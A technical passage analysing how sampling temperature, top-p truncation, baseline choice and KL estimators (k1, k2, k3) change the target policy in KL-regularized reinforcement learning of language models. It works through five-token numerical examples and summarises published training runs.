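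V(s) = β · log Σ_v π_ref,T(v | s) · exp(V(s, v)/β)

Here (s, v) is the text with token v appended. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the general formula and the optimal policy that goes with it. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, use the backward recursion in the setting that fits language models, where each choice fully determines the next state. The optimal probability of a token is π_ref,T(v | s) · exp((V(s, v) − V(s))/β). Raising it to the power T and rescaling gives the temperature-one policy:

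π*(v | s) ∝ π_ref(v | s) · exp(T · V(s, v)/β)

At the last position, V(s, v) is the reward, so the β/T rule holds exactly. Earlier positions depend on soft values, which the objective computes using penalty β and the tempered reference. An ordinary temperature-one run with penalty β/T would use β/T and the original reference, and would generally get different soft values.

In this example, the reference is the model from the previous table, T = 0.5, β = 0.25, and only ab earns reward 1. The β/T rule predicts the same result as an ordinary run with a penalty coefficient of 0.5.

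1. At T = 0.5, the reference's probability of b after a is 0.012 instead of 0.10. The soft value of a is 0.25 · log(0.988 + 0.012 × 54.6) ≈ 0.126, and that of b is zero.
2. At temperature one, the weights of the first tokens are 0.6 · exp(0.126 × 0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.772 for a and 0.4 for b. The probability of a is therefore 0.659.
3. In the ordinary run, the soft value of a is 0.5 · log(0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39) ≈ 0.247. The probability of a is 0.711.
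4. After a, both runs give b a probability of 0.451. The rewarded response has a total probability of 0.297 in the tied run and 0.320 in the ordinary run.

No single penalty describes the tied run, because the second token matches a penalty of 0.5 and the first matches one of 0.74. If ba earns the reward instead, the error has the opposite sign. The first token is then b with probability 0.779, compared with the rule's prediction of 0.737, and it matches a penalty of 0.44.

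These errors arise because the objective values each early choice by what follows it at temperature T. With a long tail of unlikely tokens, that value can differ greatly from the value at temperature one. For example, with T = 0.5 and β = 0.25 as before, suppose that after a the one rewarded token has probability 0.1 and 900 unrewarded tokens have 0.001 each, while nothing after b earns a reward. Tempering raises the reference's probability of the rewarded token from 0.1 to 0.92, which makes a a much better first choice. At temperature one, the tied run multiplies the odds of a over b by 7.1, compared with 1.6 under the β/T rule and 6.4 in an ordinary run with the nominal penalty of 0.25. The first token therefore moves as if the penalty were weaker than β, although under the rule it would be twice as strong. The last token does follow the rule. After a, users get the rewarded token 99.8%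 of the time at T = 0.5 but only 45% at temperature one.

Real vocabularies have long tails, so a case like this could arise in practice. For responses of many tokens, β/T is at best a rough guide, and the example shows that it can give the wrong direction at an early position.

An untempered reference avoids the problem as long as users sample at the training temperature, because the optimum p*(y) is then the ordinary Gibbs target over whole responses, at any length. If they sample at temperature one, the software applies the power T to each token's probability instead of to the whole response's, so the formula π_ref(y)^T · exp(T · r(y)/β) and the entropy equivalence become approximations. The error is small in the example with reward on ab, where the rewarded response has probability 0.537 and the formula gives 0.526. A known shortcut for changing β after training has a similar limitation.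 It mixes the logits of the trained model and the reference token by token, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as an approximation to the optimum at another penalty.

### Evidence from training runs

There is little direct evidence on the shifted target. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, notes that using the same temperature for the sampler and learner changes the objective, and includes two of these "tied" runs as controls. The runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with T = 0.8 and β = 0.001. The sampler used a copy of the learner that was replaced only every 96 or 192 steps. With replacement every 96 steps, the tied run ended at 86.4% accuracy. A run on the same data seed with everything at temperature one ended at 86.1%, and one that tempered only the sampler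 ended at 85.6%. With replacement every 192 steps, the tied run reached 84.3%, while three runs that tempered only the sampler reached between 84.8% and 85.9%.

These small differences show that tying the temperature did no obvious harm, but they cannot show how the target shifted. Pan measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and dividing all logits by the same number does not change which token that is. The penalty was also very weak. At β = 0.001, a correct answer's weight in the Gibbs target increases by a factor of exp(1000), so the target consists almost entirely of correct answers whether the effective penalty is 0.001 or 0.00125. Detecting the shift would require a much stronger penalty and an evaluation that samples the trained model at temperature one.

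## When only the sampler's temperature changes: does the target survive?

Some trainers, including ROLL in Wang and colleagues' survey, do not divide the learner's logits by the sampling temperature. Without truncation, they sample from μ ∝ π^(1/T) but compute the learner's probabilities and the penalty at temperature one. Without importance weights, the update is no longer the gradient of J. The Gibbs target can still be a fixed point of training, but whether it is now depends on the baseline. When the sampler and learner match, the baseline does not affect the expected update.

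### The stationarity condition

Put the log-ratio inside the reward and call the result the penalised reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The code subtracts a baseline b, and the expected update is E_{y∼μ}[(R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)]. A policy is stationary if this expectation is zero. For a single-token response, inserting the softmax score gives the expected update to token v's logit:

μ(v) · (R(v) − b) − κ · π(v), where κ = E_μ[R − b]

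Setting it to zero for every token gives the stationarity condition:

R(v) − b = κ · π(v)/μ(v)

The constant κ is the average advantage under the sampler. If μ = π, the ratio on the right is 1, so R must be constant for any baseline, and only the Gibbs target makes it constant. If μ differs from π, the ratio varies from token to token, and R is constant only if κ is zero.

Cao and colleagues prove the same condition for whole responses, for a learner with separate logits after every prefix. They sum μ(y) · (R(y) − b) over all responses that share a prefix. Stationarity requires this total to divide among the possible next tokens in proportion to the learner's probabilities. Applying this at each token until the response ends gives μ(y) · (R(y) − b) = κ · π(y). The proof requires every token's advantage to use the log-ratio of the whole response. If each token's advantage uses only that token's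 log-ratio, the penalised reward at the target varies from token to token and the proof fails.

### When the baseline is the sampler's mean

Suppose b is the mean of R under the sampler. Then κ = 0, and R(y) must equal b for every response the sampler can draw. A tempered sampler can draw every response the learner can, so at any T the Gibbs target is the only solution that keeps every response possible. At that target, R(y) = β · log Z for every response, so every advantage is zero and the sampling frequencies make no difference.

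Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, call this property generation consistency. They turn it into a training method, AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization), whose loss is half the variance of R under the sampler. The variance is zero at the Gibbs target. They prove that the target is the only minimiser among policies that can produce the same responses as the reference, for any sampler that can also produce those responses. Since ∇R = −β · ∇log π, the gradient of the loss with the sampler held fixed is

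−β · E_μ[(R(y) − E_μ[R]) · ∇log π(y)]

Gradient descent on this loss is, up to the factor β, the update above with the sampler's mean as baseline. The decoupled run differs slightly because its sampler changes whenever the learner does. Each step reduces the variance under the current sampler, and the next step uses a new sampler.

The result still holds when the mean is estimated from a group of responses. Counting a response's own R in the group mean only rescales the expected update under any sampler, as it does at temperature one. At the target, all the R values in a group are identical, so the advantages are zero in every group, not just on average. Near the target, however, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales tiny differences in R up to ordinary size, which keeps the learner moving.

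### When the baseline is shifted

If b lies below the sampler's mean of R, κ is positive, and the expected update gains an extra term κ · (μ(v) − π(v)) that pulls the learner towards the sampler. If b lies above the mean, κ is negative and the term pushes the learner away. For a tempered sampler, π(v)/μ(v) = Z_T · π(v)^(1−1/T), where Z_T is the sum of π(u)^(1/T) over all tokens. The stationarity condition becomes an implicit equation for the bent target:

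π(v) = C · π_Gibbs(v) · exp(−(κ/β) · Z_T · π(v)^(1−1/T))

with C chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

A shift can easily arise by accident. If the code subtracts the group's mean reward before subtracting β times the log-ratio, the baseline is the mean of r instead of the mean of R, and κ = −β · E_μ[log-ratio]. This order of operations is harmless at temperature one. The table gives the equation's solutions for the five-token example, first with this baseline and then with a fixed κ.

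| Token | Gibbs target | Mean reward as baseline, T = 0.7 | Mean reward as baseline, T = 1.2 | κ = +0.05, T = 0.7 | κ = −0.05, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.191 | 0.228 | 0.133 | 0.177 | 0.201 |
| Second | 0.080 | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Third | 0.032 | 0.086 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Fourth (reward 1) | 0.695 | 0.516 | 0.808 | 0.745 | 0.655 |
| Fifth | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.008 |

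With the mean reward as baseline, κ settles at −0.35 for T = 0.7 and −0.45 for T = 1.2. The learner moves away from the sampler, so its policy becomes flatter when the sampler is sharp and sharper when the sampler is flat. At T = 0.7, the unrewarded fifth token is three times as likely as under the reference, although the Gibbs target makes it only a third as likely. The same κ has less effect at T = 1.2, where π/μ varies less between tokens. At that temperature, the rewarded token has probability 0.683 with κ = +0.05 and 0.706 with κ = −0.05.

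The zero in the table is exact, because at T = 0.7 the fifth token's only stationary probability is zero once κ exceeds about 0.026. The penalty can raise a token's probability only when the sampler draws that token. As the token becomes rarer, a sharp sampler's rate of drawing it falls faster than its probability, so the penalty's upward push fades before the downward pull does. This could not happen with a fixed sampler, because the log-ratio would eventually grow large enough to stop the decline. The token disappears gradually because the downward pull also weakens as the token becomes rare.

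A baseline shared between prompts also produces a shift, because β · log Z depends on the prompt. It is 0.29 in the five-token example and 0.83 for an easier prompt on which the reference already produces the rewarded answer half the time. If a batch contains both prompts and uses one common mean as the baseline, κ at the Gibbs target is −0.27 for the five-token example and +0.27 for the easier prompt, so the target is no longer stationary for either.

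### Cao, Yuan and Xie's two routes

Cao and colleagues ask which updates of this kind can leave the optimal policy in place. They allow each response a weight ω(y), so the update is E_μ[ω(y) · (R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)], and they call it consistent if the optimal policy is stationary. This is a weaker demand than an unbiased gradient, since the update may point in a different direction from ∇J everywhere else. With a KL penalty, they prove that a consistent update must have at least one of two properties at the optimum:

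- ω(y) is proportional to π(y)/μ(y) for the whole response, which is an importance weight.
- The baseline equals the optimal soft value, β · log Z, so every advantage vanishes.

With weight ω(y), the stationarity condition is μ(y) · ω(y) · (R(y) − b) = κ′ · π(y) for some constant κ′. At the optimum, R(y) − b is the same number for every response. If that number is not zero, dividing by it shows that ω(y) is proportional to π(y)/μ(y). If it is zero, b is the soft value and the condition holds for any weight, with κ′ = 0. Without a KL penalty, R is the plain reward, which still differs between responses at the optimum, so only importance weights remain.

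The sampler's mean of R is a convenient baseline because it equals the soft value at the optimum and doesn't require computing Z. Whole-response importance weights recover the true gradient, but they multiply one ratio per token, so their variance typically grows exponentially with length. Pan's experiments with a cooler sampler used importance weights on individual tokens, which is why Pan describes cooling as changing where the samples come from but not the objective. A decoupled run without weights depends entirely on the penalty and the baseline.

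The result assumes that R includes the penalty. Tang and colleagues compared AGRO with a policy gradient that adds the gradient of the exact KL divergence as a separate term. On a small problem with samples from the reference policy, only AGRO converged to the Gibbs target.

It also assumes that the model's own choices fully determine the text, as in ordinary generation. Cao and colleagues note that with random transitions the penalised return is constant only on average, so individual responses can still have nonzero advantages and the target is generally not stationary. Transitions would be random, for example, if the model called a search engine whose results change.

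### Training without a KL penalty

If β is zero, nothing preserves the target. When the baseline is the sampler's mean reward, stationarity requires every response the sampler can draw to earn the same reward. A policy that produces only correct responses meets this condition, but so does one that always gives the same wrong answer. If the baseline is shifted from that mean, the term κ · (μ − π) remains even when all responses earn the same reward, and no log-ratio term grows to offset it.

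*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses a simple version of this failure, with rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline and a sampler that differs from the learner. (REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient.) Correct responses pull the learner towards the sampler's distribution over correct responses, while incorrect ones push it as far from the sampler as possible, driving logits towards minus infinity. The paper finds that a baseline, early stopping or a KL penalty towards the sampler can limit the damage, but only by partly or wholly ignoring the incorrect responses.

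The closest experiment to a decoupled run at β = 0 comes from *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on its own correct and sufficiently short responses, with no penalty and no baseline. These responses had advantage 1 and all others had 0, so κ was the success rate. Training was stable at T = 1. At 0.3 and 0.6, the responses became far too short, and accuracy declined or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss rose steadily and training did not converge.

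A positive κ predicts this kind of feedback. Suppose all responses are correct and each round of training fits the sampler's distribution exactly. At T = 0.6, every round raises the token probabilities to the power 1/0.6, so after five rounds the original probabilities have been raised to the power 12.9. Temperatures above one flatten the distribution, and this effect also compounds over rounds. However, the experiment does not isolate this cause because it has no run in which the learner also divides its logits by T. Cooler or hotter samples might have caused trouble even in such a run.

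### Response lengths, clipping and limited models

Common training losses give every token equal weight, so long responses count for more. The net advantage, which is the average over tokens, can then be nonzero even when the average over responses is zero. For example, if a group has two correct responses of 500 tokens, each with an advantage of +0.5, and two incorrect ones of 1,500 tokens, each with an advantage of −0.5, the net advantage is −0.25. In Wang and colleagues' runs, which had no KL penalty, the net advantage was about −0.08 when responses that hit the length limit counted as failures.

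With the full penalised reward and the right baseline, every advantage is zero at the Gibbs target, so the net advantage is zero too. Away from the target, the net advantage pushes the learner towards or away from the sampler, which affects entropy during training.

Many trainers make several updates from one batch and use clipping to ignore a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours. Clipping also has no effect at the target, where the advantages are zero and so the updates are too. Away from the target, it can remove unequal amounts of positive and negative advantage, which creates a net advantage. Wang and colleagues found that sampler mismatch had seven times as large an effect on entropy with four clipped updates per batch as with a single update. They measured this with truncated sampling and no KL penalty, so the factor may not carry over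 to temperature.

A more basic limitation concerns what the network can represent. The argument needs a learner that can make R constant over all responses. A network that cannot do so ends in a compromise, and the sampler affects which one. Suppose that in the five-token example the learner can only raise or lower the third and fourth tokens together, by adding the same number θ to both logits. With the sampler's mean as baseline, the stationarity condition for this learner is

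θ = μ(fourth token, given third or fourth)/β

At temperature one, the rewarded fourth token makes up 4/14, or 29%, of draws from the pair, so θ = 1.14 and the pair's probability rises from 0.14 to 0.34, the best that such a learner can do on J. At T = 0.7, the rewarded token makes up only 21% of those draws, so the pair looks less valuable and its probability rises only to 0.28. At T = 1.2, the probability reaches 0.37, which is too high. Shifting the baseline also changes θ, and at T = 0.7, κ = −0.26 would bring the pair back to 0.34. But finding that value requires already knowing the right answer, and a single constant cannot in general correct many parameters. Real networks share parameters across very many prefixes, so some error of this kind is likely, though nobody has measured its size in a decoupled run.

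### A stationary target is not always reached

The five-token learner reaches its target, given exact expected updates and small steps. Let d(v) be the target's logit for token v minus the learner's. Up to a constant, R(v) = β · d(v), so the expected update changes v's logit in proportion to β · μ(v) · (d(v) − E_μ[d]). The sum of d(v)² falls at the rate 2β · Var_μ(d). It stops falling only when d is the same for every token, which makes the two distributions identical. This result holds for any sampler that gives every token some probability, including one that changes with the learner.

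The sampler's temperature affects how fast the policy approaches the target. At the first step, the expected update to the rewarded token's logit is 0.038 at T = 1, 0.015 at T = 0.7 and 0.054 at T = 1.2. Near the target, the error in a rare token's logit shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to how often the sampler draws that token. The fifth token has probability 0.0032 under the target, but a sampler at T = 0.7 draws it with probability 0.00037, so correcting its logit takes about 8.5 times as long as at T = 1.

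With real samples, the learner gets no direct information about responses that never appear. Cao and colleagues quantify this for a fixed set of responses to n prompts. They analyse the policy π̂ that minimises the variance of R on that set and prove that, with probability at least 1 − ζ and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (H + B) · √((1 + C) · log(|Π|/ζ)/n)

Here π* is the optimal policy, H is the response length, B bounds β times the log-ratio, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, which must include π*. C measures coverage by the largest chi-squared divergence (the average of (π/μ − 1)² under μ), summed over token positions, between the sampler μ and any policy π under consideration. The bound is therefore useful only if the sampler often produces whatever any candidate policy, even a bad one, might produce.

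A small test of the theory used six binary choices per response. One option at each step earns +1 and the other −1, the reference picks at random, and β is 0.4. The optimal J is about 4.35, against 0 for the reference. The data came from a fixed sampler that took the better option 97% of the time, with eight responses to each of 128 prompts. Minimising the variance gave a policy whose J was 1.37 below the optimum. That policy put substantial probability on choices absent from the data, where nothing constrained it. With a sampler that took the better option 99.9% of the time, the shortfall stayed near 1.5 even with a million prompts. Both the trained policy and the optimal one had a measured variance of essentially zero, so minimising the variance did not favour the optimal policy.

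Cao and colleagues largely solved the problem by lowering the baseline by a small constant δ (a positive κ). They show that this is the same as adding some supervised imitation of the sampled responses, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the same shift as imitation of an older version of the policy. In the first experiment above, δ = 0.0039 reduced the shortfall from 1.37 to 0.0027, and the theoretically recommended δ of 0.039 reduced it to 0.0002. Much larger shifts made the policy copy the sampler and left a shortfall of about 0.04.

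They also prove a second regret bound for this shifted baseline, which requires the data to cover only the comparison policy, such as π*, and not every candidate. The recommended δ shrinks as 1/√n, so the target is only approximately stationary, but it becomes less distorted as the amount of data grows. The shift no longer helped when the sampler rarely made choices that the optimal policy needed, and at β = 1.6 both methods fell about 0.8 short.

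A decoupled run differs from this setting because it draws fresh samples from a sampler that follows the learner. If the learner moves probability onto an unseen response, the sampler becomes more likely to draw it, and the penalty can then correct the mistake. A flat sampler helps this correction, while a sharp one slows it. A sharp sampler also makes the baseline shift riskier than with fixed data, because the sampler sharpens along with the learner, as the vanishing fifth token shows.

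Coverage becomes much worse in long responses. Suppose every position in a 1,000-token response has the five-token reference distribution. At temperature one, 54% of responses contain the fifth token at least ten times, compared with about one in 16,000 at T = 0.7. Training at T = 0.7 would then almost never evaluate the penalised reward on the kind of text the learner produces at temperature one.

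## What the KL penalty measures when its samples come from another distribution

The Gibbs target survives a tempered sampler if the code subtracts the log-ratio from the reward and then uses the sampler's mean of R as the baseline. Many trainers instead apply the penalty as a separate term in the loss, and most of them estimate the divergence by averaging log-ratios over sampled tokens. When the tokens come from μ, that average is no longer KL(π‖π_ref). Adding and subtracting log μ inside it gives

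E_μ[log(π/π_ref)] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

When its samples come from another distribution, the KL penalty measures the sampler's KL divergence from the reference minus the sampler's KL divergence from the learner. This difference is not the KL divergence of either the learner or the sampler from the reference, and it is negative whenever the sampler is closer to the reference than to the learner.

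Suppose the learner in the five-token example has reached the Gibbs target, where its true divergence from the reference is 1.63. Samples at T = 0.7 give an estimate of 2.19 − 0.05 = 2.14, nearly a third too high. Samples at T = 1.2 give 1.38 − 0.01 = 1.37, about a sixth too low. A trainer that adjusts β to hold the measured KL at a set level would therefore settle on a different β at each sampling temperature.

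The average log-ratio can be negative. Suppose training has only flattened the learner, so that it equals the reference at T = 1.2, and the engine samples it at T = 0.7. The true divergence is 0.011, but the average log-ratio is −0.029. The error appears only once the learner has moved away from the reference.

### Splitting the divergence under truncation

Truncation divides the vocabulary at each position into the kept set S and a discarded set D. A kept token's probability is the kept mass times its renormalised probability, π(v) = π(S) · π_S(v), and the same holds for the discarded set and for the reference. Substituting these products into the KL divergence splits it exactly into three parts:

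KL(π‖π_ref) =
π(S) · KL(π_S‖π_ref,S) (within the kept set)
\+ π(D) · KL(π_D‖π_ref,D) (within the discarded set)
\+ π(S) · log(π(S)/π_ref(S)) + π(D) · log(π(D)/π_ref(D)) (between the masses)

Here S is always the learner's kept set, including where it divides the reference. The average log-ratio over sampled tokens is

E_μ[log(π/π_ref)] = KL(π_S‖π_ref,S) + log(π(S)/π_ref(S))

When the samples are truncated, the KL penalty includes the divergence within the kept set and half of the comparison between the masses, but nothing from within the discarded set. The following learner has drifted from the five-token reference within both sets and in the masses. Top-p 0.9 keeps the learner's first three tokens, with a kept mass of 0.91.

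| Token | Reference | Learner | Log-ratio | Probability of being sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.660 | 0.10 | 0.725 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.170 | −0.39 | 0.187 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.080 | −0.22 | 0.088 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 0.018 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.072 | 1.97 | 0 |

The true divergence is 0.107, of which 0.019 comes from differences within the kept set, 0.075 from differences within the discarded set, and 0.014 from the change in how probability is split between the two sets. The sampled log-ratios average −0.023. The fifth token is now seven times as likely as under the reference and accounts for most of the divergence, but it never appears in a training response.

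A learner with separate logits for every prefix would hardly drift this way, because the logit of a token that wasn't sampled changes only when κ is nonzero. Real networks share parameters across prefixes, so an update that helps at one position can raise the probability of an unwanted token at another.

A trainer can estimate from samples alone how the kept tokens have shifted relative to one another. A change in kept mass adds the same offset to every log-ratio at a position, so the trainer cannot separate that offset from a token's own shift when only one token is drawn there. But it can calculate the kept mass of both models from their logits if S is known. Calculating the divergence within the discarded set also requires logits, because samples carry no information about it.

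The trainer already computes the logits, but holding them for a large vocabulary takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, propose a compromise called Top-k KL. It computes the divergence terms exactly for the k most probable tokens, then samples one token from the rest and weights it to represent the whole tail. This gives unbiased estimates of the KL and its gradient at each position. In a synthetic test, leaving out the tail gave a smaller error until the number of samples passed a critical level, so they suggest keeping the tail for small k and consider dropping it reasonable for large k. An engine that truncates to the same k tokens cannot supply the tail token, so the trainer would have to sample it from the learner's full distribution.

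Even exact next-token divergences are incomplete, because the trainer computes them only at prefixes the sampler has produced. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-1.7B was trained on samples from an outdated copy of the learner. In two of three runs that never resynchronised the copy, accuracy fell below its starting level by step 40 and answers shrank to about 26 tokens. After these collapses, on responses drawn from the learner itself, about 90% of the divergence from the initial policy came from tokens to which that policy gave a probability below 0.001, up from at most 14% before. On the sampler's prefixes, the next-token KL of the collapsed runs looked the same as in runs that kept learning. The mismatch came from stale weights, not truncation, but the failure is the one we would expect from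 the split: the learner moved to text that the sampler rarely produced, so the KL measured on the sampler's prefixes did not reveal the change.

### Log-ratios outside the kept set

A zero probability makes some divergences infinite and leaves others finite, depending on which distribution contains the zero.

Under truncation, KL(π‖μ) is infinite because the learner π gives some probability to tokens that the sampler μ cannot draw. Importance weighting fails for the same reason. *Stale but Stable* (2026) formally requires that every token possible under the learner also be possible under the sampler, and its experiments meet this condition by turning truncation off. KL(μ‖π) is finite and equals −log π(S), where S is the set of tokens that truncation keeps. It is 0.051 when those tokens have a total probability of 0.95 under the learner.

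KL(μ‖π_ref) is finite too, but truncation alone puts a floor under it:

KL(μ‖π_ref) = KL(μ‖π_ref,S) − log π_ref(S)

If the reference gives the kept set a probability of 0.95, the second term is about 0.051 nats per token (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). Over 1,000 such tokens it adds up to about 51 nats, even if the learner has not changed. With an untruncated learner, KL(μ‖π) cancels this term at the start of training. The term appears in the penalty when the trainer renormalises the learner over S and leaves the reference unrestricted.

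The 51 nats are a real divergence, since the truncated policy never produces the reference's rare tokens. But the learner can reduce them only by writing shorter responses or steering towards prefixes where truncation keeps more of the reference's probability mass. If the penalty is in the reward, it therefore acts partly as a length penalty. At β = 0.05, a response 1,000 tokens longer than the rest of its group loses 2.6 more units of reward than they do, which is more than the usual reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, the difference is 0.05. A group baseline removes the average penalty but not the difference between long and short responses.

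Truncating the reference to its own kept set is worse. At the Gibbs target of the five-token example, top-p 0.9 keeps the fourth, first and second tokens under the learner, but the first, second and third under the reference. The rewarded fourth token then makes up 72% of the samples but has a reference probability of zero, so its log-ratio is infinite. Any restriction of the reference therefore has to use the learner's kept set.

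### Three estimators and their gradients

A 2020 blog post by John Schulman popularised three formulas for estimating the KL from a single sample, known as k1, k2 and k3. When a trainer adds one of them to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient is the score multiplied by a weight:

| Estimator | Formula | Weight on the score |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | log-ratio | 1 |
| k2 | ½ · (log-ratio)² | log-ratio |
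| k3 | π_ref/π − 1 + log-ratio | 1 − π_ref/π |

When samples come from π, k1 and k3 both average to the true KL, while k2 only approximates it. The estimator k3 is appealing because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1 when the two policies are close. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have chosen penalties for how well they estimate the KL, although training uses only the penalties' gradients.

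Even as an estimate, k3 requires the sampler to cover everything the reference can produce. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a sampling distribution uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and a reference uniform from 0 to 2. The KL is log 2, or 0.69, but k3 averages 0.19. k3 also underestimates the KL, by 1 − π_ref(S), when a renormalised learner is compared with an unrestricted reference. If the kept mass is 0.95 and nothing else changes, k3 gives 0.0013 nats a token instead of 0.051, so the logged total over 1,000 tokens would be 1.3 nats instead of 51. For the drifted learner in the earlier table, k3 gives 0.021 against a true divergence of 0.107. That value looks more plausible than k1's −0.023, which is visibly wrong because a KL divergence can't be negative.

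### k1 as a loss

The weight of k1 is 1 for every sample, so its expected gradient is just the average score, which is zero under π but not under μ, as Wang and colleagues show with the identity

E_μ[∇log π] = −∇KL(μ‖π)

where μ is treated as fixed. Minimising β · k1 therefore increases KL(μ‖π), which pushes the learner away from the sampler. The effect is the same as lowering every advantage by β.

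At the first step of the five-token example, with β = 0.25 and T = 0.7, this term lowers the first token's logit by 0.030 per unit of step size and raises the others. A genuine KL penalty would have no effect here, because the learner still equals the reference. With truncation, the term raises the logit of every token the sampler discards by β · π(v).

If the reward baseline is the sampler's mean reward, training at T = 0.7 settles where the rewarded token has probability 0.923 and the other four have 0.019 each. Under the reference, the first token is 60 times as likely as the fifth. Training makes these two equally likely because nothing in the update depends on the reference. At T = 1.2, training does not settle this way, and the rewarded token's probability rises towards one.

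Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at temperature one with β = 0.5 and could barely distinguish k1 as a loss from no penalty. Shah and colleagues found that training became more unstable when they made four updates from each batch, with Qwen2.5-7B collapsing at every β they tried. They suggest that the cause may be noise, made worse by the older samples. The identity suggests a further cause. After the first update, the sampler is an earlier version of the learner, so k1 pushes the learner further in the direction it has just moved. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the noise.

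### k2 as a loss

For k2, the weight is the log-ratio, as it is when the penalty is in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the two have the same expected gradient on-policy, treating the whole response as a single action. Under μ they differ because the baseline includes a penalty in the reward but not one in the loss. If the code subtracts only the mean reward, κ is −β · E_μ[log-ratio], and the learner moves to the same bent target as when the penalty is in the reward but left out of the baseline.

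This shift occurs only when a reward holds the log-ratios away from zero and their average acts as a constant shift. Without a reward, k2 leads the learner back to the reference under any sampler that can draw every token, because the weights vanish only when all the log-ratios are zero.

Subtracting the sampler's mean log-ratio from each weight removes the shift, and the loss becomes half the variance of the log-ratio instead of half its mean square. For a penalty kept separate from the reward, Liu and colleagues instead recommend applying baselines only to the reward, so as not to change the strength of the penalty. They also recommend importance weights, and when these are exact, a constant shift has no effect in expectation. Without importance weights, which they say implementations commonly omit, following the advice on baselines distorts the target.

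Under truncation, the missing baseline also moves probability out of the kept set S. The expected update to a discarded token's logit is −κ · π(v), which is positive whenever the sampled log-ratios average more than zero. If S stayed fixed, this would continue until the kept mass had fallen enough to bring that average back to zero. The measured KL is the same average, so it would then be zero even though the learner had diverged from the reference both inside and outside S.

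### k3 as a loss

GRPO, the group-baseline method used to train DeepSeek-R1, made k3 a common choice. Even when the samples come from π, the expected gradient of k3 is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), rather than KL(π‖π_ref), because multiplying the weight by π(v) gives π(v) − π_ref(v). At temperature one, the five-token learner converges to a probability of 0.763 for the rewarded token, above the Gibbs target's 0.695.

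The weight cannot exceed 1 however far a token's probability rises above the reference, but its magnitude grows without bound as the probability falls towards zero. For a token that has risen from 0.04 to 0.695, the weight is 0.94 and the log-ratio is 2.85. For a token that has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001, the weight is −99 and the log-ratio is only −4.6. The negative weight raises the token's probability when the code minimises the loss. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the weight under π is the chi-squared divergence of the reference from the learner, which can become very large if the learner gives even a few tokens far less probability than the reference does.

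On-policy, these huge weights are rare enough that their average effect stays bounded. With a tempered sampler μ, the expected pull on a token v towards the reference is π_ref(v) · μ(v)/π(v), before the normalising term. For T above one, μ/π grows without limit as the token becomes rare under π, and so does the pull. For T below one, the ratio goes to zero, so the pull fades when it is most needed. Under truncation, a token outside the kept set gets no such pull. Truncation therefore avoids the huge weights, but only by excluding the neglected tokens that k3 would otherwise restore.

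The table compares the policies that training with each penalty leads to in the five-token example, with β = 0.25 and only the engine applying the temperature. All three losses use the sampler's mean reward as the baseline.

| Penalty | Rewarded token, T = 0.7 | Rewarded token, T = 1 | Rewarded token, T = 1.2 | Fifth token, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward, baseline E_μ[R] | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.003 |
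| k1 as a loss | 0.923 | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | 0.019 |
| k2 as a loss | 0.516 | 0.695 | 0.808 | 0.032 |
| k3 as a loss | 0.726 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.006 |

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2's gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy, though generally less so than k1's or k3's. In this example the ranking of k2 and k3 is reversed. The endpoint for k2 moves much further with the sampling temperature than k3's does, and lies further from the Gibbs target at both 0.7 and 1.2. The paper's claim concerns the gradient, not the endpoint, and a stale sampler differs from a tempered one. Still, being correct on-policy does not make k2 the safer choice when the samples come from another distribution.

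### What the training comparisons show

Liu and colleagues also compared k2 and k3 as losses. With the same coefficient, k2 kept the 1.5-billion-parameter model closer to the reference and gave less variable rewards. On a 7-billion-parameter model, k3 sometimes reached higher accuracy early on, but with a larger divergence and less stable training. This fits the k3 loss's weight on each token, which levels off at 1 as the token's probability rises above its probability under the reference.

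Shah and colleagues favour putting the log-ratio in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B's scores with this penalty were on average 6% higher (relative) on mathematics tests than with k3 as a loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting k3 in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every β tested. A likely reason is that k3 is positive whether the learner gives a token more probability than the reference does or less. When the learner draws a token that has become too rare, the penalty therefore lowers the reward and makes the token rarer still.

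Subtracting the log-ratio summed over the response from the reward penalises each token for all the divergence that comes after it, whereas a loss at each token penalises only the divergence at that token. Zhang and Ba argue that long reasoning with reliable rewards gains nothing from the longer-range penalty, and they recommend the per-token loss. That loss does not have the whole-response Gibbs target as its optimum, even with exact sampling, so the disagreement over where to apply the penalty is partly about which objective is worth optimising.

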